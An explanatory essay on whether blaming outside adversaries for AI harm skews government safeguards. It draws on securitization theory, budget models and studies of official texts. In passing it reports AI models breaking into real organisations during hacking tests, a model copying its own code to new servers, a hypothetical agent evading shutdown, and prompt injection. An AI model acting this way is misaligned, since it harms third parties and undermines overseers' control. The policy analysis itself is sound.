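# How blaming outside adversaries for AI harm affects which safeguards governments build

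## The claim and the two kinds of safeguard it distinguishes

Governments describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Some officials warn that a hostile state, terrorist group or criminal could use a capable AI system to do damage. Others warn that the system itself could make errors or behave in ways nobody intended, even when everyone around it means well. Critics claim that adversary framing, the practice of describing AI harm as the work of an outside actor, affects which safeguards governments build. They argue that a minister who talks mostly about enemies will end up with export bans and checks on customers, and will neglect the slower work of making AI systems reliable and controllable. The claim is unsettled, and several findings count against it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

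Events in the summer of 2026 illustrate both descriptions. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which instructed US security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Two developers then disclosed break-ins by their own models that no hostile user had directed. Seven weeks after the order, OpenAI said its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, while the company was testing them, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) how its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises, after a set-up mistake left the exercise machines connected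 to the internet.

The contrast is less neat than the dates suggest, because some break-ins happened before the order and were only disclosed after it. The earliest of Anthropic's three cases went back to April, and in September Anthropic added a fourth from January. Outsiders also cannot tell which models the government's tests cover. The White House finalised its testing framework in August without releasing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed the range of models it covers among the questions nobody outside could answer.

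The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had made the claim a year earlier, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that English has separate words for safety and security, where Chinese has one, and that "security" usually implies an attacker. It expresses concern that a focus on harms with "a clear perpetrator" would leave out an AI system that simply malfunctions in a power grid or a financial market, and compares this to worrying about who flies an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is sound. The comparison assumes that attention to one comes at the expense of the other, but aviation authorities both vet pilots and inspect airframes, and doing more of one does not oblige them to do less of the other. Evidence is needed to tell whether AI policy involves such a trade-off.

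### A chain of four links

A claim that talk alters policy is hard to test whole. It comes apart into four links, and each leaves a record that anyone can check:

1. Officials name an outside enemy. Speeches, strategies and the preambles of laws show whether they do, and how often.
2. Priorities change. The evidence lies in an agency's work plans: the risks it studies and the tests it runs.
3. Laws and institutions change. Statutes, orders and the remits of public bodies show what someone must now do, or may no longer do.
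4. Money changes. Budgets, grants and staff numbers show what governments pay for.

Trump's order is an example of officials naming an enemy. He wrote of hardening computer systems against "external threats" and protecting American inventions from theft by "adversaries". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, summarised the order as framing AI partly as "an emerging attack vector" in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the order alone shows little about whether this language led to its measures, because the same people wrote both and may have chosen the measures first, then picked words to match.

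Any step between blaming an adversary and building a safeguard can also fail. A minister can speak of enemies while AI testing continues unchanged, and a parliament can pass a law without funding its enforcement. Showing that such talk affects budgets therefore requires evidence about budgets as well as about what officials say. Scholars of securitization, the process by which officials turn an issue into a security threat that justifies exceptional measures, do offer reasons to expect that talk of enemies will lead to changes in testing, law and spending.

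### Misuse, system failure and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI system to do damage. For example, a fraudster misuses a chatbot by having it write convincing scam messages to pensioners. Adversary framing often describes a real threat. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, concluded that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

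System failure is harm that comes from an AI system's own errors or unwanted behaviour, and it can happen without a hostile user. The cases Bengio and colleagues list include a system that cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist. A traveller who buys a ticket because of that answer loses money, even though nobody intended harm.

Loss of control is the severe form of system failure, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and is hard or impossible to bring back under control. For example, a firm might let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, run its computer accounts, then try to switch it off and discover that it has copied itself to rented machines and is still moving money. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented to it as its own code to new servers, but Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems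 still lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. Their evidence dated from before December 2025, before the break-ins of 2026 came to light.

Loss of control also has degrees. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale by Stix and colleagues that combines how much harm occurs with how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes little harm and is easy to interrupt, a "bounded" loss of control causes severe harm that people can still stop, and a "strict" one causes severe harm that persists. The Anthropic break-ins look like deviations, since the models kept to the exercise and did not try to hide their actions. But Anthropic's view of them changed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models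 were misaligned, meaning that their behaviour conflicted with what their developers intended, because they explained away signs that their targets were real and pressed on recklessly.

By 2019 analysts commonly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives around it, even if nobody abuses it and it works as designed. Their best example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators later established that it had detected the victim in time to brake, so better sensors would not have prevented the death. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks into malicious use,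 malfunctions and systemic risks. "System failure" covers roughly what earlier writers called accidents, but avoids the suggestion some readers hear in "accident" that nobody was negligent.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also made the observation on which the whole claim rests, that how people categorize a risk shapes the remedies they look for. People who think about misuse look for ways to change a malicious person's motives or access, while people who think about accidents look for more careful engineers and for systems that humans can understand. If that is right, a government that settles on a category has already partly chosen its safeguards. They argued this from examples and did not measure it.

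In practice, misuse and system failure overlap. In a prompt injection attack, a criminal hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page obeys them against its user's wishes. The attack involves both a criminal and a fault in the system, and a check on customers would not catch it because the customer is the victim. A hostile state might also release a free model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code for certain users. A government could ban the model, which would target the state, or examine it for flaws, which would also find accidental ones. Bengio and colleagues add the case of someone who deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control. Even in the 2026 break-ins, people had told the models to attack something, though not the companies the models hit.

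### Sorting the safeguards

Safeguards are easier to sort by what they act on than by the cause of harm, because causes overlap. An outsider-directed safeguard works only against hostile people. A system-directed safeguard works on the AI system's own behaviour and would matter even if every user were honest. A two-purpose safeguard helps against both misuse and system failure.

| Safeguard | Kind | Reason |
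|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Outsider-directed | They keep chips or models from rival states and change nothing about how a model behaves at home. |
| Customer checks | Outsider-directed | The seller looks into who the buyer is. An honest buyer passes and may still receive a faulty system. |
| Refusal training | Mainly outsider-directed | Developers teach a model to decline dangerous requests. This does little when a model causes harm that nobody requested. |
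| Biology capability tests | Outsider-directed | Testers ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and that someone must want one. |
| Cyber capability tests | Two-purpose | A model that can break into networks may do so for a criminal or in error. |
| Weight security | Two-purpose | Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Barriers against thieves also hinder a model from copying itself out. |
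| Incident reporting | Two-purpose | Investigators need the report before they know whether a criminal or a fault was the cause. |
| Independent audit | Two-purpose | Outside assessors can examine defences against theft or the model's own conduct, depending on their brief. |
| Liability for developers | Two-purpose | A developer who must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, whatever the cause. |
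| Tests for deception | System-directed | Testers check whether a model misleads the people who oversee it. |
| Interpretability research | System-directed | Researchers study a model's inner workings to find out why it behaves as it does. |
| Shutdown capability | System-directed | Operators can stop a system that misbehaves, whoever is using it. |
| Limits on use inside the developer | System-directed | They restrict what a model can reach before it has any outside customers. |

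Some of these placements are arguable, and the verdict on a policy can depend on them. Cyber capability tests are especially hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. A hacking test bears only on ability. The June order includes such a test, so it does address system failure, but only through one of the three conditions. Classifying the test as a measure against outsiders would make the order look more lopsided than it is. Uuk and colleagues note a similar overlap for tests of persuasion and self-copying, which are relevant to both misuse and loss of control.

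Refusal training is distinct from the filters that developers add to a released model to block dangerous requests and actions. Anthropic's models had been through safety training when they broke into the three organisations, but the tests ran without the filters. Anthropic later found that the hacking filters on one of its newer models would have stopped all three of the July cases. Filters that the company built to stop criminals would therefore have caught a system failure, although they would not have made the model less reckless.

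An audit's scope depends on the auditor's instructions. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's hacking test, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. That audit would improve a test of what models can do but would not examine what they tend to do. Anthropic, by contrast, agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to its records and staff so that METR could investigate the break-ins.

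Liability is hard to assign when several AI agents from different makers interact and something goes wrong. It is also different from criminal law. Trump's June order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, a measure aimed only at outsiders.

### What would count for and against the claim

The best evidence for the claim would be that system-directed safeguards shrank or stalled after officials began blaming adversaries, and fared better in places where officials described AI risks more broadly. It would count against the claim if governments constantly blamed adversaries but still expanded deception tests, or if they cut system-directed safeguards before they began blaming adversaries.

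Other explanations, such as a dislike of regulation, could produce the same pattern. Trump opened the June order by attacking "overly burdensome regulation" and ruled out using its section on model testing to create a compulsory licence for new models. A president with those views would probably not have required tests for deception, whichever enemy he named, if any.

Another explanation is that officials follow the evidence. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They advised regulators neither to dismiss the risk nor to divert resources from risks with firmer evidence. A government that took this advice would spend more on misuse even without rhetoric about adversaries. But they also warned that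 the evidence on loss of control may always look weaker than it should, because responsible researchers cannot realistically stage the most dangerous situations, and that regulators should allow for this. An official who thinks in terms of enemies may be less inclined to do so, which makes it difficult to separate the two explanations in any single decision.

The words "away from" in the claim are also ambiguous. They can mean that system-directed safeguards get a smaller share of the effort, or that they get a smaller amount. Suppose a government spends 10 million on outsider-directed safeguards and 10 million on system-directed ones. If it later spends 45 million and 15 million, the system-directed share falls from 50% to 25%, but the amount grows by half. If it instead cuts the budgets to 2 million and 8 million, the system-directed share rises to 80%, but the amount falls by a fifth.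 Because the share and the amount can move in opposite directions, the same budget change can be cited as evidence of either neglect or commitment.

Safeguards that serve two purposes make the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose 30 of the 45 million in the bigger budget went to weight security and cyber tests. Then 25% of the money went to purely system-directed safeguards, but 75% went to safeguards that give some protection against system failure, so the same budget can support opposite conclusions.

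Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on what is scarce. If a research problem takes a certain sum to solve, a shrinking share does no harm as long as the amount is sufficient. The share matters more when the total cannot easily grow. For example, few people can test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), so the hours they spend on bioweapons questions leave them less time to look for deception.

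## Why naming an enemy could narrow the choice of safeguards

Securitization theory describes how officials use public statements to decide which dangers come first. Scholars in Copenhagen developed it to explain military and political disputes, and later writers applied it to climate change and AI. The theory gives reasons to expect that naming an enemy will narrow the choice of safeguards, and some reasons to doubt it.

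### How an issue becomes a security matter

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. A head of government who calls a problem a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it, whether or not the danger is real. Wæver even wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one.

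Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed this idea into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise its parts in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For example, a minister might tell parliament that a hostile state will use stolen AI models to shut down the country's hospitals, and ask for the power to ban model exports overnight.

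- The securitizing actor presents the issue as a threat. Here that is the minister.
- The referent object is the thing that needs protection. Here that is the hospitals.
- The existential threat is a danger to the referent object's survival. Here that is the hostile state's attack.
- The audience accepts or rejects the claim. Here that is parliament.
- The exceptional measures go beyond ordinary politics. Here that is a ban without the usual consultation.

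A referent object, the thing a security claim says must be protected, can be almost anything people value. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives examples ranging from a form of government to a single industry or a local species.

The process also depends on the audience, which may refuse the minister's claim. Wæver's example is communist Eastern Europe, where governments for decades called unwanted change a security matter and suppressed it. In 1989 nobody at the centre of those governments would make that claim any longer, and it stopped working.

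Trump's order of June 2026 partly fits these definitions. He named adversaries and told security agencies to build a classified test, but he ruled out a compulsory licence for new models, which would have departed further from ordinary politics.

Critics object that securitization theory puts too much weight on speeches. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, describe later research that finds securitization in routine practices and tools. A ministry could hand AI testing to intelligence officers without any minister mentioning an enemy, and a researcher who read only speeches would miss it.

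The theory also explains how officials win permission for exceptional measures better than it explains which measures they choose. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that securitization can justify many such measures, including export controls, a crash programme to build more powerful AI, and even mass surveillance. Predicting that securitization favours safeguards aimed at outsiders therefore requires a further argument.

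### Threat logic and risk logic

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threat logic from risk logic in a discussion of climate change, a danger with no attacker. Under threat logic, officials plan to defend something valuable against an enemy, while under risk logic they plan to manage the conditions that make harm possible. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) uses the distinction to compare Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted it for AI. The table follows Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's version, with an AI example in the last row.

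| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials describe | An enemy that endangers survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem like any other |
| What they plan | Defence against the enemy | Better management and more resilience | Trade-offs with other goals |
| What they can justify | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions, such as safety margins | Compromise |
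| Example: a model that can break into networks | Keep it out of hostile hands | Restrict it until tests show how it behaves | Weigh its benefits against the cost of rules |

Under threat logic, the model in the last row is dangerous because of who might obtain it. Under risk logic, the danger depends on conditions such as what the model can do, what it tends to do and how well the networks resist attack. Some of these are properties of the model itself, so officials have a reason to examine it.

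However, threat logic and risk logic do not correspond exactly to outsider-directed and system-directed safeguards. Banks check their customers' identities as routine risk management, and AI companies could do the same without anyone declaring an emergency. Risk logic can also lead to drastic measures, and Morsut and Engen count the COVID-19 lockdowns as an example. Official wording does not always show which logic is in use. Rhinard and colleagues found that officials presented risk-oriented securitization of climate adaptation as business as usual.

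### From the enemy to the safeguard

Five mechanisms could connect a named enemy to a narrower set of safeguards. Each could operate without the others.

**Blame falls on someone who can intend harm.** Prosecutors can deter a criminal, and export controls can keep chips from a hostile state, but neither prevents a model from misreading an instruction. Wæver raised the same difficulty about pollution. He argued that security has traditionally concerned one will trying to override another, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintentional, though no less serious. An ordinary malfunction, such as the invented discount for bereaved passengers, fits security language as badly as pollution does. Loss of control fits it better, because a model that resists shutdown resembles an opponent. This mechanism therefore gives more reason to expect governments to neglect everyday errors than loss of control.

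**Security agencies take charge.** Wæver warned that calling something a security issue still makes people think of threat and defence, and gives the state a leading role. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that concern about AI and national security drew in the US Department of Homeland Security, particularly its offices for weapons of mass destruction and for cybersecurity. Staff in such offices know how to look for weapons and intruders, but may have little experience of asking why a model deceives its overseers. Talk about enemies may also come from agencies already in charge, since Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that a public body's mandate appears to affect how it talks about AI.

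**Secrecy limits outside checking.** Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that once AI becomes a security matter, officials can dismiss outside experts for not having seen the real capabilities and can withdraw decisions about risks and benefits from public scrutiny. Secrecy is easier to justify for a hacking test, whose details could help attackers, than for a test of whether a model deceives its overseers, where outside researchers might spot a flaw in the method. The White House's unpublished testing framework fits this pattern, but secrecy does not prove securitization, because companies also withhold details for commercial reasons.

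If the danger is a rival state's AI, governments have a reason to protect domestic AI developers as part of the national defence, and a rule that slows those developers can look like help for the rival. Leicht adds that the leading developers stand to gain, because close ties to government and expensive security requirements keep newcomers out.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China is already weakening risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody must act. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the risks of routine living, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He held that in a democracy the experts measure the risk and elected decision-makers decide how much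 to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies and AI safety organisations now do both, and use terms such as "safety case" more loosely than engineers do.

The nuclear comparison also suggests that naming an enemy does not always narrow the choice of safeguards. Starr developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Americans still set strict limits. Khlaaf and Myers West blame weaker safety standards on talk of "existential" AI risk as well as talk of China. If they are right, warnings about loss of control can weaken standards too.

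Measurable threats may crowd out vaguer risks when governments set budgets. Morsut and Engen describe a threat as a concrete danger with a clear source and time frame, and a risk as possible harm from many sources at an uncertain date. An official can count the networks a model breaks into and report the number to a legislature. A tendency to deceive is harder to count, and Uuk and colleagues called the overall case for loss of control only "weakly plausible". Morsut and Engen did not study competition for budgets, so the crowding-out is an inference from their distinction. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that inference, because they were system failures with named victims and dates.

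### Threats to all of humanity

Security claims can also present something as a threat to all humanity, which is called macrosecuritization. Warnings that AI could escape human control often take this form. In principle, this offers a way to treat AI as a security matter without blaming another country. Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that such claims seldom dominate because states and similar groups easily see each other as threats, while someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

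In his doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied why international efforts against threats to everyone's survival fail. According to a summary on a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he examined efforts to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. He concluded that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. When leaders think first of national security, they put their country's power ahead of everyone's survival, and the effort fails.

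Sears named three things that decide which way leaders lean:

- how stable the balance of power is;
- how strong the domestic groups that press a security claim are, and what they want;
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

Three cases are a small sample, and the AI case is not over. A later article on the atomic bomb, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), builds on Sears and adds another reason for failure. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened humanity at all. President Truman was only half persuaded that it called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments depended on the weapon and found it hard to give up. If AI follows the same course,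 doubt about the evidence could delay safeguards even when governments have no rival to fear.

Sears's work bears on the claim about safeguards only indirectly. He explains why countries fail to cooperate, which matters most for safeguards that no country will adopt alone, such as a limit on how fast developers train stronger models. A government can test its own companies' models for deception without a treaty. Hobson and Corry (2023) also criticise speaking for humanity, asking in *Existential security* whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

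### What a security framing can add

Security language attracts attention and money. Wæver quotes Buzan's view that national security has "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". A government that ignored AI until someone mentioned hostile hackers might then hire testers who also find faults that no hacker caused.

Some safeguards directed at AI systems themselves may even depend on security language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think ordinary politics can support a duty to report test results, as it does for medicines and aircraft. They expect that securitization would have to come first if the government were to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. Leicht opposes rapid securitization but sees why it tempts safety advocates. Republicans in the United States have little appetite for regulating a commercial product, but might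 agree to make a strategic asset safer. On that view, without security-minded safeguards there could be hardly any safeguards.

Governments can mobilise on a large scale without building more safeguards. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would mostly produce more capable systems.

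Loss of control can also be a national danger in its own right. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal scheme that covers it alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scheme borrows from the US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and it works in three phases:

1. Before release, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident, even if it has hurt nobody.
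2. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency can coordinate an emergency response.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with some access to the model's inner workings, and can require every relevant developer to improve its safety and security procedures.

Suppose a developer has claimed that its model never evades monitoring, and an engineer then catches the model doing so. Under Ortega's scheme, the developer would have a day to report it, whether or not a criminal was involved. The scheme shows that a safeguard described in the language of national security can cover system failures as well as criminal acts. However, Ortega designed it for publicly released systems and left developers' internal use as a possible extension. The 2026 break-ins happened during developers' own tests, so the basic version might have missed some of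 them.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer another defence, which they call positive linkage. A country that protects itself against a danger it shares with others may also protect them. If a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen, it can require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and can tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would make other countries safer without an international agreement. Similarly, a US rule that protected model weights from Chinese spies would also protect them from criminals.

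They think national action could be a first step towards agreements. They argue that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The precedent is flawed, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly kept a weapons programme. Ortega cites the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory, which killed 68 people within six weeks.

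Positive linkage also spreads protection from one country to another, which is different from extending protection against misuse to cover system failure. Limits on biological capability and checks on DNA orders target hostile people. Securing model weights, however, helps against both misuse and system failure, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that it could make it less likely that AI progress speeds up out of control. They conclude that policy based on managing risks works better in the long run than policy based on identifying threats.

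Leicht adds that officials have a choice. Writing in 2025, Leicht saw little sign that the US government was treating AI as a military matter. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits. Leicht blamed the expectation of securitization on people with reasons to promote it, including AI companies, defence contractors and safety advocates. If enough people prepare for a security-led policy, their preparations help to bring it about, and the resulting secrecy and contracts are hard to undo. The June 2026 order has since made Leicht's picture of a mostly civilian policy out of date. The argument about choice still holds, and it complicates the claim that security language shapes policy. If officials adopt that language because they expect security policies, then the policies are partly a cause of the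 language.

### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are invented. They show how a tilt towards misuse interacts with a bigger budget.

An official divides a budget B between outsider-directed safeguards, which receive m, and system-directed safeguards, which receive s. The official expects harm p from misuse and harm q from system failure if nobody spends anything. Spending reduces each harm with diminishing returns, so the official wants to minimise

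p·exp(−a·m) + q·exp(−a·s), where m + s = B.

The number a measures how well spending works. With a = 0.5, each unit of money removes about 39% of whatever harm is left.

At the best split, the last unit spent on either side does the same amount of good, since otherwise the official could do better by moving money across. That condition is

a·p·exp(−a·m) = a·q·exp(−a·s).

Cancelling a and taking logarithms gives

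m − s = ln(p/q)/a.

| Weight on misuse : system failure | Budget | Outsider-directed | System-directed | System-directed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 4 : 1 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 4 : 1 | 14 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 40% |

If a speech about hostile hackers makes the official weigh misuse four times as heavily as system failure, and the budget stays at 10 units, system-directed safeguards fall from 5 units to 3.6. If the speech also persuades the legislature to raise the budget to 14 units, those safeguards get 5.6. That is more than they had before the speech, but their share of the budget has fallen from 50% to 40%. With equal weights, the official would have given them 7 of the 14 units.

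The gap between m and s does not depend on the budget, so each extra unit of money is split evenly between them. System-directed spending returns to its original level once the budget grows by ln(4)/0.5, or about 2.8 units. Naming an enemy therefore reduces system-directed spending only if it raises the total budget by less than about 28%.

That result assumes the official can move money freely. If the legislature reserved all 4 extra units for defence against hackers, the official could still raise spending on system-directed safeguards to 5.6 by moving 2 of the original 10 units. If the legislature also fixed the division of the original 10, that spending would stay at 3.6. Safeguards that protect against both harms have the opposite effect. At the best split, if such a safeguard is at least half as effective against each harm as one aimed at that harm alone, a further unit spent on it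 does at least as much good as a unit spent on a single-harm safeguard.

Spending more on safeguards against misuse is a mistake only if officials have misjudged how much harm each risk would cause. If misuse really would cause four times as much harm, dividing the money equally would be a poor use of it.

### Two comparisons from outside AI

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials prepared for emergencies with a very clear enemy in mind. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which in 2003 absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the body responsible for disaster relief. The federal government also gave state and local emergency services new grant money, much of it tied to terrorism. In August 2005 a different danger struck when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf Coast. The federal response was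 slow and confused, and the following year Congress gave the relief agency more independence within the department.

The sequence fits the mechanisms in which security agencies take charge and funding goes to threats from an enemy. It does not fit the idea that measurable threats crowd out vague ones, because hurricanes are frequent and forecasters measure them closely, while terrorist attacks are rare and hard to predict. Attention seems to have depended more on whether a threat came from an enemy than on the evidence about it.

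Hurricane Katrina is weaker evidence that the focus on terrorism caused the deaths. The floodwalls that failed had design faults that predated 2001, and a radio or ambulance bought for a terrorist attack also works in a flood. The grants also added new money, so a smaller share for natural disasters did not necessarily mean less money for them.

Research on climate change is also divided. The Environmental Peacebuilding Association's *Climate Change and National Security Strategies* concluded that such strategies often contained poor policy choices, and that civil ministries did better by dealing with the underlying environmental change. That supports the worry about which agency takes charge, although defence and environment ministries would probably differ whatever words they used. In a chapter on climate security, Oels describes earlier research that found security talk had a negligible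 effect on climate policy, then disputes it with later studies that found a change in international policy. If the earlier research was right, officials can describe a problem as a security threat for years without changing which safeguards governments build.

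## What studies of official language find

Researchers have studied what officials, experts and companies write to look for the early steps by which blame might shape safeguards, from naming an enemy to proposing a measure. Some coded texts by hand, some scored policies with software, and others traced who keeps repeating the story of an AI race with China. The results show which words appear alongside which proposals, but provide much less evidence about whether the words led to the proposals.

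### A hand count of 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 "speech acts" about AI (reports, orders, public statements and articles) from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. For the government texts, they searched departmental websites and kept documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. They also kept documents that did not fit their expectations.

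They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization". Most codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. Their sharpest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which made some developers report their test results, and a report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. The percentages are shares of all codings in each document.

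| Code | Biden's 2023 order | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |

The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place its report under threat logic and Biden's order under risk logic. They do not treat the order as ordinary politics, because Biden wrote about "national security dangers".

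They also counted how often two codes appeared together across the whole collection.

| Code | With "regulation" | With "militarization" | All appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adversary" | 1 | 18 | 255 |
| "Risk" | 66 | 27 | 1,135 |

The raw counts exaggerate the difference because "risk" is more than four times as common as "adversary". As a share of each word's total, "regulation" accompanied "risk" about 5.8% of the time and "adversary" about 0.4% of the time. "Adversary" appeared with "regulation" once, but would have done so about 15 times at the rate for "risk". "Militarization" showed the opposite pattern, accompanying "adversary" about 7.1% of the time and "risk" about 2.4% of the time.

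This finding fits the claim better than anything else in the language studies. But "regulation" is not the same as safeguards directed at the AI system. A legal duty to check customers is also regulation, though it is directed at outsiders. An army's programme to make its own AI reliable is directed at the system, but might well count as militarization. The code "control" appeared with "adversary" 13 times, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not separate export controls from human control of an AI system.

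Another weakness of the pooled counts is that a few long documents can supply most of them. If most mentions of adversaries come from reports about the military, and those reports hardly discuss regulation anyway, the single overlap reflects which documents mention adversaries, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if the White House began to mention them more.

In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings, four times the commission's share. The service is a research office with no military mission, and it used military words because Congress needed a report on a military subject. A document's subject may therefore shape its vocabulary as much as the agency's mandate does.

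Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise politics as a further explanation, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, and Trump's own orders were mixed. His 2019 order had a section on protecting the American advantage in AI from rivals, while his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies read more like risk management. The commission's report and Biden's order differ in author, mandate, president, year and type of document, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

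The scientists' statements help distinguish alarming language from language about adversaries. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based, although it names no enemy. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". So in this collection, frightening language often appeared with proposals to restrain AI, but language about adversaries did not.

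The sample is small, with twenty-five texts split among three groups, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no measure of how closely two coders would agree. Because they searched for government documents about security, risk and threats, they cannot say how often American officials discuss AI in those terms.

### Scoring 91 policies by machine

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that handles far more text, which they describe in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. It scores a policy from 0 to 100 on each of five goals, two of which are national security and safety. They wrote a weighted list of topics as the rubric for each goal and revised the rubrics after interviews with 24 specialists.

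| National security rubric | Weight | Safety rubric | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and military uses | 20% | Testing and evaluation | 25% |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | 20% | Incident reporting | 15% |
| Export controls | 15% | Cybersecurity, except against states | 15% |
| Foreign influence and espionage | 15% | Human oversight | 15% |
| Cyber defence | 15% | Whistleblower protection | 10% |
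| Coordination among agencies and allies | 15% | Independent audits | 10% |
| | | Physical and individual safety | 10% |

The scoring works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the policy into passages of 200 words, each of which overlaps the next by 50.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, compares every passage with a description of every rubric line.
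3. For each line, the software keeps the score of the best-matching passage and ignores the rest.
4. It multiplies each line's score by its weight and adds up the results.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, scored 55.70 on testing, which has a weight of 0.25 and adds 13.9 points to the law's safety score. It scored 62.73 on incident reporting, which has a weight of 0.15 and adds 9.4 points. With the other five categories, the safety score is 55.28.

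Carvão and colleagues applied the tool to 91 policies they considered exemplary, most of them American, including 20 filed under safety and 19 under national security. They then ran it on 883 US government documents from a Georgetown University database.

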